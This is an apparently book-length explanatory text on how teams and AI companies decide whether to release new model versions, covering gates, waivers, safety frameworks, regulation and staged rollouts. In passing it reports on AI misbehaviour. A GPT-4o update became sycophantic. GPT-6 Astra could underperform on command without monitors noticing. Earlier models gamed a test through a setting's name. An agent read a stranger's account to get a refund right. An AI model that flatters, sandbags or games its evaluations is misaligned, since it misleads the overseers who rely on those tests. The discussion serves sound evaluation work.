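For the most serious items, passing a rerun isn't enough to clear the candidate. If the assistant reveals an address once and then behaves correctly 60 times, the failure is still real, and even the 60 clean attempts alone would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 5%. The shop should decide which items are this serious before it runs the suite, because afterwards people who want the release will be tempted to call each failure minor.

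## Turning many results into one release decision

Suppose the online shop tests its next candidate on four measures and gets mixed results. The figures are invented, and each weight reflects how much that measure matters to the shop.

| Measure | Weight | Incumbent | Candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests handled correctly | 40% | 84% | 90% |
| Clear and polite replies | 20% | 80% | 88% |
| Replies within five seconds | 20% | 70% | 80% |
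| Attempts to get another customer's data that the assistant resists | 20% | 99% | 90% |
| Weighted score | | 83.4% | 87.6% |

The candidate is better at almost everything, but it gives away private data in 10% of attempts instead of 1%. Whether it passes depends on how the shop combines the results.

### Rules for combining results

If every test must pass, the privacy result stops this candidate. But under this rule, false holds become more common as the team adds tests, just as they do when it adds slices.

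Under a weighted score, the candidate passes with a gain of 4.2 points. Privacy has half the weight of correct handling, so a gain of half a point in correct handling offsets a loss of one point in privacy. With this candidate's other gains, privacy could fall to 69% before the weighted score dropped below the incumbent's. The shop would have to give privacy more than 45% of the total weight to stop this candidate, and a candidate with larger gains elsewhere could still pass.

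Overlapping measures distort a weighted score too. Maiorano measured success and helpfulness separately, found that they matched perfectly across all 38 runs, and merged them. A weighted score that included both would have counted the same thing twice.

A weighted score is a reasonable way to choose between candidates that are all acceptable, so *Agent 评测，正在成为 AI 产品的新分水岭* (2026), a practitioner's article on the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网, seems to go too far in arguing that a combined score has no value for a release decision. The shop could set a floor of 98% for privacy, reject any candidate below it, and rank the rest by weighted score. Floors suit measures where no gain elsewhere makes up for a loss. The article recommends similar strict limits on the steps an agent takes, since an agent can reach the right result by breaking a rule. For example, the shop's assistant might pay the correct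 refund after reading a stranger's account.

With a floor of 98%, a candidate that scores 97.9% fails and one that scores 98.1% passes, though the difference is probably noise. Many teams would rather have people decide close cases, and the statistical rules for comparing versions suggest where to draw the lines. The shop could release a candidate that it has shown to be non-inferior, stop one for which the test has detected harm, and let people decide about the rest. With 500 items, 8% churn and a one-point margin, that means releasing a candidate that is at least 1.1 points ahead and stopping one that is more than 3.1 points behind.

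However, about 80% of candidates exactly as good as the incumbent would then land in the middle, compared with about 20% if the suite had 5,000 items. A team with a small suite therefore hasn't automated much of its decision. 虎嗅网's article proposes reserving people for writing the rules in new areas, settling disputes in high-risk cases and checking the automated graders. That is realistic only if the tests settle most other cases.

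### A gate with five measures

The gate Maiorano built for a marketing assistant checks each build against five thresholds. It promotes a build that meets all five, rejects one that falls below 70% of any threshold (the "rollback" verdict), and holds the rest for engineers to examine.

| Measure | Threshold | Rejection line | Range over 38 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task success | 80% | 56% | 91.5–100% |
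| Context kept in research conversations | 90% | 63% | 100% |
| Time within which 95% of replies arrive | 15 seconds | – | 8.0–14.6 seconds |
| Safety tests passed | 95% | 66.5% | 96–100% |
| Answers that cite a source where they need one | 80% | 56% | 50–100% |

The thresholds came from experience with the assistant before the study. For example, staff gave up on replies that took longer than 15 seconds.

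The gate promoted 36 builds, rejected two and never held one, so the middle zone remains untested. It rejected the builds in the first two runs, both because only half of the answers that needed a source cited one. Maiorano then recalculated the verdicts with some measures removed. Without the citation measure, all 38 builds would have passed, while removing the safety measure changed nothing. The paper presents this as confirmation that the gate caught two severe failures. But this argument is circular, because the paper counts a build as a severe failure on the grounds that the full gate rejected it.

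The floor for task success is too low to catch many regressions. Builds usually scored 92–95% before the study, and Maiorano set the floor at 80% to leave room for new features. A build could therefore fall from 92% to 80% and still pass. Between two consecutive runs on 106 tests, task success fell from 97.2% to 91.5%, or six more failures, and the gate promoted the build. The drop may have been noise, since the next run scored 96.2%, but it didn't trigger a review because the gate compared builds only with fixed floors.

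The rejection line for safety is even harder to defend. The safety tests include attempts to extract personal data and to override the assistant's instructions, yet a build that failed 30% of them would get a hold, the same verdict as a build that failed 6%. This happens because the 70% rule becomes more lenient as the threshold becomes stricter. Before the gate rejects it, a build can have 2.2 times the permitted failures for task success and 6.7 times for safety. Maiorano suggests a safety threshold of at least 99% for healthcare, and at 99% the multiple would be 31. A better rule would base the line on failures. For example, rejecting any build with more than twice the permitted failures would put the safety line at 90%.

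The published pseudocode also treats a longer wait as a better result. A gate that followed it exactly would have promoted none of the 38 builds, because they all took less than 15 seconds. The real gate evidently worked differently, but anyone who copies the pseudocode would need to fix this error.

Maiorano also checked the automated verdicts on 60 individual test cases. The system had failed 20 of them and passed 40. Two people and a grading model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged the replies without seeing those verdicts. The model agreed with the system on 63.3% of cases, a kappa of only 0.13. The published figures imply these counts:

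| Judge | Accepted, of the 40 that the system passed | Accepted, of the 20 that the system failed |
|---|---|---|
| First person | 34 | 14 |
| Second person | 36 | 18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 | 13 |

The second person accepted 90% of both groups, so these judgements had no relation to the system's verdicts (kappa 0.00).

Maiorano argues that the low agreement is expected because the gate and the judges assess different things. Of the 20 failures, 16 were slow replies and four involved errors in routing or in extracting the measurements, none of which a reader can see in the text. That explains why the judges accepted so many failed cases. The nine replies that the system passed and Gemini rejected are still a concern, because they included replies that broke off early, invented product features or used the wrong language. If Gemini was right about all nine, more than a fifth of the sampled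 successes should have been failures. The two people rejected fewer, six and four, and their kappa with each other was only 0.36, so the true share is uncertain.

This single-author study covers one system over four weeks, before the assistant's first launch to outside customers. It shows that a team can run an explicit gate on every code merge, typically in about seven minutes, and publish enough detail for others to find the gate's weak points. It can't show how often the gate lets harmful versions through. Maiorano reports that no promoted build led to a rollback in later runs, but the same gate judged those runs.

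### Why OpenAI released the sycophantic GPT-4o

Maiorano's gate gave people no way to object to a build simply because they disliked it. OpenAI's release process in April 2025 allowed such objections, but the company overruled them. The safety evaluations set a minimum standard that a build had to meet. The company then made an overall judgement from the other scores, the A/B test and the expert testers' impressions, with no fixed rule for combining them.

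The GPT-4o update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward signal, a score the model is trained to increase, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the combined changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company had trained the candidate partly on the same kind of rating that the A/B test counted, so the test's good result was weaker evidence than it seemed.

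Much of the other evidence favoured the update. In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2025) estimates that the company had hundreds of signals to check before release. The release process had no test for sycophancy, even though staff had discussed the risk for some time and the Model Spec, the company's published description of how its models should behave, discouraged it. Researchers at the company were also studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but their work wasn't yet part of the release process. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing, and some experts were more concerned about a change in tone and style.

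OpenAI says it had to decide whether to withhold the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It released the update because users in the A/B test favored it, and after the rollback it called that decision "the wrong call".

In May 2025, OpenAI promised to explicitly approve a model's behaviour before every launch. Problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality could block a launch, even if the only evidence was an indirect measurement or a tester's impression, and even if the A/B test looked good. OpenAI also promised to add tests for sycophancy, offer some updates to volunteers for feedback first, and publish known limitations with small updates as well as large ones. It hadn't announced the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.

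### Whether a tester's doubts should block a release

The new rule does not specify how strong an impression must be to stop a launch. The argument for letting impressions stop one is that even many good scores are not evidence against a fault that none of them measures. Lambert points out that researchers are used to trusting what they can measure, and that having so many measurements makes it easy to assume they cover everything.

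Suppose one candidate in ten has a serious fault that the suite can't detect. Testers feel uneasy about 60% of the faulty candidates and 15% of the sound ones. Their unease about a candidate then raises the chance of such a fault from 10% to 31%. A team that considers releasing a faulty candidate four times as bad as holding back a sound one should release only if the chance of a fault is below 20%, so it should hold this candidate back. But if testers feel uneasy about half of all sound candidates, their unease raises the chance only to 12%, and the team should release.

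The main objection is that testers may well be uneasy that often. Lambert notes that odd-feeling models are common, that finding out what is wrong with them can be very hard, and that relying on such judgements feels risky. People who are used to the old version may dislike any change of tone. One stubborn tester could stop every update, and a manager could present a commercial objection as a bad feeling about the model. Testers also may not see what an average user sees, because Lambert suggests that many people in leading labs use carefully written prompts or special versions.

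The GPT-4o case doesn't show how often testers are right. It became famous because their unease proved justified, and companies have little reason to report launches where users didn't mind what testers disliked.

A team can reduce the risk of arbitrary vetoes by briefly investigating a tester's doubts. The tester supplies example conversations, and the team writes down the suspected fault as a question. For GPT-4o, the question might have been "Which reply agrees with the user more than it should?" People then answer it for pairs of replies, one from each version, without knowing which version wrote which. If they picked the candidate in 120 of 200 pairs, the result would be nearly three standard errors above an even split. The team could finish this in days and would then have a new test for later releases.

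The team should also log every doubt and what happened afterwards, even when it released the candidate anyway. After enough releases, it can replace the invented 60% and 15% with its own figures and see whose doubts justify a delay.

Sometimes an investigation finds nothing and doubts remain. Whoever makes the decision should then give a lot of weight to the harm a delay would do. Delaying an update to a chatbot's personality by a few days does little harm, so a vague but persistent doubt seems a good enough reason to hold it. The same doubt would be a poor reason to delay a fix for an assistant that gives dangerous advice.

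### Waivers and launch dates

A waiver is a decision to release a candidate that has failed its gate. The GPT-4o launch wasn't a waiver, because no rule made the testers' objections binding. Companies sometimes go ahead with a release even though they know a result is worse, as Anthropic did with Claude Code's lower reasoning effort and OpenAI did with GPT-5.6 Sol.

The person who approves a waiver should be responsible for harm to users but not for the launch date. Maiorano's gate sends held builds to the engineering team, which may be too close to the work to judge it fairly. In the online shop, the head of customer service would be a better choice than the manager of the assistant project. Some floors, such as the one for private data, should have no waiver.

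A launch date is a real cost, and it can reasonably change a decision. Suppose again that a false release costs four times as much as a false hold, and that missing the date costs as much as a false hold. The company pays for the missed date whether or not the candidate is sound. If *p* is the chance that the candidate is harmful, releasing is now cheaper when

4*p* < (1 − *p*) + 1,

which raises the limit from 20% to 40%. The danger is that the company bears the cost of missing the date while users bear much of the cost of a false release, so a manager with a deadline will tend to overestimate one and underestimate the other.

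Deadlines can weaken a gate without anyone signing a waiver. If a team reruns a failed test on fresh items until the candidate passes, a harmful candidate with a 5% chance of passing on each attempt has a 19% chance of passing within four attempts. A deadline can also leave too little time for testing. Apollo Research had reservations about its results for GPT-6 Astra partly because testing time was short.

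A good waiver record lets somebody else check the decision later. For privacy tests, Kota (2026), in *How to catch AI privacy violations in data pipelines and agent workflows*, recommends recording how serious the failure would be, the relevant versions of the model, prompt and other parts, who must fix it, and which changes require a new test. A waiver also needs the failed result, the reason for releasing anyway, the name of the person who approved it and an expiry date. An entry for the shop might read:

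"Build 431 missed the margin for Spanish returns by 1.2 points. We are releasing it because it corrects a wrong refund deadline in all languages. The head of customer service has approved the release until July 15. We will check 100 Spanish returns chats a week and go back to build 412 if more than eight fail."

Lowering the threshold instead of granting a waiver hides the exception, because the candidate then appears to have passed, and weakens the gate for every later release. If the same test needs a waiver at most releases, the team should decide whether the threshold is wrong or people are ignoring it.

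### Release on automated results alone

Many companies plan to let some changes through without a human decision. VentureBeat repeatedly surveyed people at companies in 2026. It asked whether they would let an AI agent change a live system based on automated evaluations alone, and whether an agent or AI feature had passed internal tests and then failed in use during the past year.

| 2026 survey | Respondents | Release on automated results alone | Failures that passed testing |
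|---|---|---|---|
| June | 157 | 34% allowed it for low-risk agents; 66% allowed it or were building towards it | 50% had one that affected customers |
| July | 108 | 75% of those that deploy agents allowed it or were building towards it | – |
| August | 140 | 56% of those that deploy agents allowed it or were building towards it | 61% of those that test had one that affected customers |
| October | – | 24% allowed it | 42% of those that test had one; about half of these reached customers |

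The June figures come from VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (2026), which also found that only 5% of respondents fully trusted automated evaluation. The most common complaint, from 29%, was that test results didn't match what happened in real use.

Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports that support for automated release fell from 75% to 56% between July and August. Over the same month, the share of companies with agents that expected to keep human approval rose from 20% to 42%. Support also fell from 88% to 61% among respondents with the final say on AI purchases, so their larger share of the August sample doesn't explain the change. The cause is unknown. Each survey reached a different set of VentureBeat readers and panel members who chose to take part, so the next survey's results could easily look different.

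The failure rates are even harder to compare. June's 50% is a share of all respondents, including the 8% whose companies ran no tests before release. Without them, it would be about 54%, which is close to August's 61% given the sample sizes. October's figure seems to come from a broader question, since only about half of the failures reached customers. Kota gives a range of 42% to 52% for the whole series, but August's 61% falls outside it.

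These percentages are shares of companies, not of releases, so a company with one failure in 200 released features counts the same as a company with two failures in two. They also don't show that human approval would have prevented the failures. In August, 61% of companies that test had experienced such a failure, but only 27% of all respondents allowed automated release, so many of the failures probably happened at companies that still required human approval for agents' changes.

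Companies that have had a failure seem keener to remove human review, according to Renascence's *85% of companies burned by an AI mistake are racing to cut* (2026), which summarises the July survey. In the October survey, companies that allowed automated release reported far more failures that testing had missed. Automated release may cause some of these failures. But companies that use more agents also have more chances to fail and more reason to automate release, and the surveys can't separate the two explanations.

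## Release requirements in safety frameworks and law

The online shop's mistakes mostly affect its own customers, but a model that can break into computers endangers people who have never used it. Leading AI companies therefore publish rules for releasing such models, and the law sets requirements for some other products.

Many of these rules set absolute limits, like the shop's floor for privacy, and a comparison with the incumbent can't replace them. Suppose two versions of a chatbot each comply with one in 1,000 requests for help with a cyberattack. The incumbent's help is no better than a web search, but the candidate writes a working attack. The candidate is therefore much more dangerous, even though both versions refuse equally often.

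According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model to reach the highest level of cyber ability, which called for stronger safeguards. It might well have passed a rule that required only "no worse than the last model", because in OpenAI's tests it handled harmful requests at least as safely as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was harder to manipulate.

### Capability thresholds

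A *capability threshold* describes an ability that would make severe harm much easier. Once a model has the ability, the developer has to apply particular safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It has two levels, High and Critical. A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems or carry out a new kind of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

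Nobody can test a description like that directly, so OpenAI chooses tests of related skills and sets an *indicative threshold* for each, a score at which the model might have the ability. OpenAI may still release a model that reaches a threshold, but it must have the right safeguards in place first.

Some thresholds are hard to define, such as the one in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) for AI that automates AI research. A model meets this one if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also met if progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further. For example, if models normally improved as much in a year as a ninefold increase in computing power would allow, doubled progress would mean improving as much in a year as an 81-fold increase would allow. Anthropic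 revised the definition in April and July 2026 and acknowledges that it has been difficult to make precise.

### Why inability is hard to show

One working exploit proves that a model can write one, but a failed attempt shows only that the model didn't succeed with the instructions, tools and time it was given. If a capable model has a 30% chance of success on each independent attempt, it would fail ten times in a row only about 3% of the time, so ten straight failures are strong evidence that a model lacks the capability. But if the evaluators left out a tool that the task requires, even a capable model would fail every time, and more attempts wouldn't help show whether it has the capability.

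Tests of dangerous abilities have often had weaknesses of this kind. Anthropic's public record of changes to its policy (Anthropic, 2026) includes lapses found in a 2024 review. Some of the company's tests hadn't let the model reason step by step or hadn't used the best of several attempts. The company thought these lapses were unlikely to have hidden much ability.

Refusals can also hide what a model knows. Astra scored 63% on a test of practical laboratory knowledge, below the indicative threshold of 80%, but its score rose to 90% when OpenAI counted refusals as correct. A time limit can hide ability. Astra took 29 hours to build its first working attack on a web browser, so it would have failed a one-day test. A model might also fail on purpose. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform, Astra could do so without the monitors detecting it.

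Tests can also overstate ability. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a set of known browser flaws, but OpenAI suspects that some of those flaws were in Astra's training data. On one task, Astra failed to exploit the intended flaw, then used a different one it had memorized.

Because of this asymmetry, companies have started to require evidence that a model is safely below a threshold, instead of waiting for proof that it has crossed one. Anthropic made this change in 2024. By February 2026, this evidence was getting harder for it to provide. It concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed its AI research threshold, but warned that such conclusions were becoming more subjective than it would like. Even so, it published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

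### What the companies require

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* uses thresholds called critical capability levels. The table compares its September 2025 version with the frameworks of the other two companies.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required for release | A published risk analysis, if the model is significantly more capable than any already analysed | Sufficient safeguards, if the model reaches High or Critical | An adequate safety case (a written argument that the risk is acceptable), if the model reaches a critical level |
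| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group | An internal governance body |
| What triggers a new evaluation | A significant rise in ability; there is also a full risk report every three to six months | A new frontier model, or a change that makes earlier reports out of date | Regular testing, with alerts meant to come before a model reaches a critical level |
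| What may give way | Safeguards recommended for the whole industry, which Anthropic doesn't promise to apply alone | Some safeguards, if a rival releases a high-risk system without similar ones | Parts of the framework, if other developers don't adopt similar rules |

The exception in the last row, which OpenAI added in April 2025, makes rules that are supposed to be absolute depend partly on what rivals release. *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) linked the change to competitive pressure to release models quickly. OpenAI has said it would announce any adjustment to its safeguards and keep them stronger than the rival's.

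Anthropic promised more in its earlier safety policies than it does now. GovAI, an AI policy research centre, says in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the company's first policy committed it to pausing if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. The May 2025 version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), still publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable.

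Anthropic dropped the unconditional promise in February 2026. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. It now promises to delay a highly capable model when it clearly leads its competitors, or when they all have strong safety measures that it hasn't yet matched. Neither condition applies when a careless rival is close behind, which is probably when the pressure to release would be greatest. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations, but it doesn't promise to.

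The writer Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises on which people had based important decisions. Anthropic's argument about rivals may be right, but it would have applied just as well in 2023. The episode shows that a company can withdraw a voluntary limit when the limit becomes burdensome.

Comparing each company with its rivals can also let safety decline gradually, as can comparing each release only with the last. Every other developer could stay slightly safer than the least careful one while the whole industry became more dangerous. Anthropic's policy has a partial safeguard against this. If the company relies heavily on such a comparison, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the directors, must approve the risk report. The report must also acknowledge when a model poses a significant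 risk in absolute terms.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on an online forum, points out that the sections on safeguards, which apply after a model reaches a threshold, don't specify how sure the company must be that the safeguards work. So two groups of leaders could apply the same framework to the same evidence and reach opposite decisions.

### The decision on GPT-6 Astra

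On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could no longer rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, a model it was still developing. That possibility was enough for the company to pause internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and to begin monitoring every use of the model as an agent.

By the release on September 3, OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the threshold. The strongest evidence came from tests in which experts supervised the model for safety but gave it no ideas. After Astra first succeeded in attacking the browser, the experts found that the version they had supplied lacked some of the usual protections. Astra adapted its attack to the official version in another 12 hours. It also found a previously unknown flaw in a well-protected operating system and used it to gain higher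 privileges within 12 hours.

Irregular, an outside security company, reported more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of the company's 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI's cautious reading seems right, given how hard it is to show that a model lacks a capability. Still, the threshold refers to "many" hardened systems, and OpenAI describes two successes from its own testing in detail, so someone who wanted to avoid the Critical label could have argued that the evidence wasn't enough.

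The conclusion that Astra was *not* Critical in biology has weaker support. It rests on four tests of skills that might help someone design a dangerous new organism:

| What the model had to predict | Astra's best score | Indicative threshold |
|---|---|---|
| How well altered virus shells form, for use in gene therapy | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| How mutations change the function of a human protein | 0.40 | 0.60 |
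| How well bat coronavirus proteins allow entry into cells | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Which mutations appear as a virus and bacterial DNA evolve together (lower is better) | 12.6 | 9.4 |

Three of the four tests were new, and OpenAI describes their thresholds, which it set after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, as preliminary. It was also retiring two older tests. In one, some earlier versions of the model had worked out how many correct answers to expect from a setting whose name included "single_true". The new results are consistent with the model being below the threshold, but nobody has shown that a cutoff between 0.59 and 0.61 separates safe models from unsafe ones.

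OpenAI responded to Astra's Critical cyber rating by adding safeguards, and still released the model. It trained Astra to refuse more attacks, added monitoring that can stop a conversation and, as it had announced beforehand, initially limited the most advanced cyber abilities to a group of testers. The Safety Advisory Group then made a recommendation, and the company's leaders decided that the safeguards were sufficient. They relied on an internal report that OpenAI published only in summary, partly because the details could help attackers. Outsiders can therefore check the evidence about Astra's abilities much better than they can check the decision to release it.

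In November, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model that OpenAI released to the public at the High level for AI self-improvement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, praises the company for admitting this, but doesn't expect its extra monitoring and alignment checks to be enough when they matter most.

### The EU's requirements

The EU AI Act classes some systems as high-risk, such as software that ranks job applicants. The online shop's assistant probably wouldn't count. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a *conformity assessment*, which checks the system, its documentation and the provider's quality controls against the Act's requirements. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but doesn't set a number.

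The provider carries out this assessment itself for most high-risk uses outside already regulated products. An outside body must assess some biometric systems, and AI in products such as medical devices goes through the existing checks for those products. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but for systems that keep learning after sale, changes the provider described in the original assessment don't count as substantial. National authorities can temporarily waive the assessment for exceptional reasons, such as protecting life and health.

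Providers must also have a plan for *post-market monitoring*, which means collecting and analysing evidence about the system's performance for as long as it is in use. None of these duties applies to high-risk systems yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

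Separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have applied since August 2025. Their developers can use a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply. Developers of the most capable models who sign it agree to define in advance the level of risk they will accept, and to release a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. They must give the EU's AI Office a report on the model and usually arrange outside testing. They can skip this testing if the model is as safe as one already assessed, or if they can't find qualified testers.

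The code gives company frameworks a legal role but leaves it to the companies to propose the limits. OpenAI (2026) published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to explain how its practices fit the code and California's law on frontier AI. OpenAI treats the *Preparedness Framework* as the foundation for both.

### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a system much closer to an evaluation gate. When a company submits a medical device containing AI, it can include a *predetermined change control plan*. The plan describes the changes the company expects to make, how it will make and test each one, and how it has weighed the benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application, as long as each one meets the plan's *acceptance criteria*.

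Suppose a company sells software that looks for strokes in brain scans. Its plan might allow retraining on images from new scanners if the retrained version passes a test on 1,000 scans that the developers have never used. That version would have to detect at least 92% of strokes and raise false alarms on no more than 8% of healthy scans (these figures are invented). If it detects only 91% of strokes, the company can't release it under the plan. The company also can't use the plan to add tumour detection, because that would change what the device is for.

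This approach fixes the criteria before anyone sees the results, and somebody other than the developer has to agree to them. US law also guards against gradual decline by keeping the reference version fixed. When a company seeks clearance for a new device by comparing it with an existing one, it must use the version that the FDA reviewed, not a later version changed under the plan.

Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, describes 12 criteria for its own releases in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025). They include predicted collision risk, performance in simulated emergencies, obedience to traffic rules and cybersecurity. Reviewers consider the evidence on each, so fewer predicted collisions can't simply cancel out a security flaw. Some criteria involve human baselines. For example, Waymo has compared its system's ability to avoid crashes with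 that of a modelled driver who is never impaired or distracted, a harder standard than the average driver.

Waymo's criteria are the company's own, unlike those in an FDA plan. US carmakers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards. California requires permits for driverless taxi services, but Waymo decides whether each new version of its software is ready. The public can check part of that decision afterwards, because crashes are visible and can be compared with human crash rates. Nobody has a comparable record for AI-assisted biological attacks, so errors in a capability threshold could go unnoticed until a disaster.

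### Who should certify a release

Under all three company frameworks, the developer decides whether its model has crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards are adequate. The main argument for outside certification is that the developer making these decisions profits from the release. The developer can also rewrite its own rules. Anthropic published five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, though most of the changes after the first were small.

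Anthropic thinks that, ideally, third parties would decide which developers must make a case for their systems' safety and whether each case is good enough. Its current commitments are much weaker. It must get outside review of a risk report only if the Trust asks for one, or if the report covers a model that has crossed the AI research threshold and the public version omits important information. Reviewers get 30 days and can publish their criticisms, but they can't block a release. A separate review, about once a year, checks whether the company followed its procedures, not whether its decisions were sound.

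In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation that would go further. Developers of the most advanced models would have to assess risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside their companies, and the government could block risky training. Amodei opposes a general pause, but under his proposal a developer might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

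One practical objection is that few people outside the companies can judge this evidence. Anthropic acknowledges that no well-established organisations or procedures exist for reviews like its own. Tests fixed in law would also go out of date. Anthropic stopped asking its board to approve tests in advance because the most accurate ones changed so often. Finally, outside approval that takes months can cause false holds.

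Another objection is *regulatory capture*, in which regulation serves the companies it is supposed to control. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, made this charge against Amodei's plan, according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Large companies can afford permanent evaluators and long risk reports more easily than new competitors can, and they would probably help write the standards.

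Amodei's commercial interest is a reason to examine the details, but it doesn't show that the plan is wrong. The waiting period, for example, would mainly slow companies that already have very strong models, including Anthropic. The fixed costs are a bigger concern. Anthropic's policy recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary work, and a law could do that by applying only to models above a certain level of ability. It would also matter who pays the evaluators and who can overrule them, since a certifier that depends on AI companies for its income shares some of their incentives.

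The FDA's plans suggest a compromise in which an outside body approves the criteria and the developer runs the tests. This works for a stroke detector because the company can say in advance what will change. It would work less well for a frontier model. OpenAI did not learn that Astra might be Critical until it tested the model, less than a month before release, so an outside certifier would have had to judge new evidence and safeguards in those few weeks.

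## Releasing to a few users first

No test before release can show exactly how a candidate will behave with real users. A team can therefore release it in stages, each with its own gate, so that any remaining fault reaches fewer people.

| Stage | What the team measures | Who bears the risk | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow running: the candidate answers real requests, but users see only the incumbent's answers | Quality, speed, cost and crashes | Hardly anyone, though a second system processes users' data | How people react, or how the conversation would continue |
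| Canary: a small share of users get the candidate | Crashes, errors, delays and other obvious faults | The users in the canary | Rare faults, small losses and slow harm |
| A/B test: random groups use each version for days or weeks | Differences in what users do and say | Everyone in the candidate's group | Harm that appears later or that nobody measures |
| Gradual expansion: the candidate's share grows in steps | Faults under heavier load and in less common uses | More users at each step | How the versions compare, once few users still have the incumbent |

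### Shadow running

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a serious fault that shadow running exposed. The researchers had trained a model to predict from ultrasound images which infants with swollen kidneys would need surgery. On held-back images from the original collection, the model scored 0.90, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. They then ran it on new patients for several months without showing doctors its predictions, and the score fell to 0.50. At the threshold they had chosen, the model predicted surgery for every kidney.

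The new patients were younger, but the main cause was the image format. The original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. When the researchers saved the new images as JPEGs first, the score rose to about 0.85. Testing on the held-back images couldn't have revealed this fault, because they came from the same collection as the training images.

Shadow running is harder with agents. If the online shop's assistant can pay refunds, a shadow copy with working tools would pay each refund twice. If the shop disables the tools, the test can't show how the copy handles the results of its own actions. Speed measurements can also mislead. Google's *Canarying Releases* warns that if both versions share a cache, the copied requests can distort the candidate's results.

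### A fault that the average hides

Suppose a large company's assistant handles a million requests a day, and 1% of them go to a canary. Normally, 5% of requests fail. The candidate has a fault that affects only resumed chats in Spanish, which make up 1% of requests, and raises their failure rate to 25%. These are the expected results after one day:

| | Requests | Failures with the incumbent | Failures with the candidate |
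|---|---|---|---|
| Resumed Spanish chats | 100 | 5 | 25 |
| Everything else | 9,900 | 495 | 495 |
| Total | 10,000 | 500 (5.0%) | 520 (5.2%) |

The total failure rate rises by 0.2 percentage points. Its standard error is √(0.05 × 0.95 / 10,000), which is also about 0.2 points, so the rise looks like noise. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate would catch this fault only about a quarter of the time. After a full release, the fault would cause 2,000 extra failures a day.

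The company could find it in three ways. First, it could score resumed Spanish chats as a separate slice, where the rise from 5 failures to 25 is about nine standard errors. Second, it could run a larger canary, but an 80% chance of detecting the rise in total failures would take roughly 75,000 requests and cause about 150 extra failures. Third, it could track a more specific signal, such as replies in the wrong language. If these normally occur in only 10 of every 10,000 requests and account for all 20 extra failures, their count would triple, even if nobody had thought of checking resumed chats.

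The company also has to report the canary's results separately. In an example from Google, a canary with 5% of the traffic fails 20% of its requests, which adds only one percentage point to the whole service's error rate. Google also advises against comparing the new version with last week's results for the old one, since people may use a service differently at weekends. Randomly splitting users between the two versions avoids this problem.

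Small companies get much less from a canary. The online shop handles 5,000 conversations a month, so a 1% canary would cover about 50 of them. Even at large services, canaries miss many faults. Waze, a navigation app, estimates that canaries can prevent a quarter of its incidents, according to *Canary analysis* (Davidovich and Chamley).

### Checking the results every day

Teams want to watch a canary closely so they can stop it as soon as something goes wrong, but an ordinary significance test is designed for a single look at the data. If two versions are identical and a team tests for a difference at the 5% level every day for ten days, it has about a 19% chance of finding one. A team that stops at the first good result will therefore often report an improvement that is due to chance.

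More frequent checks make this worse. In *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022) simulated 100 comparisons between identical versions and tested for a difference after every new pair of observations. Two ordinary tests raised false alarms in 57 and 64 of the comparisons. A *sequential test*, which remains valid no matter how often you check it, raised none.

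Lindon and Malek (2020), in *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data*, describe a sequential test that needs only a count of failures. In its simplest form, the candidate and the incumbent get equal random shares of the traffic. Let *a* be the candidate's failures, *b* the incumbent's, and *n* the total. After each failure, the team calculates

2ⁿ × *a*! × *b*! / (*n* + 1)!

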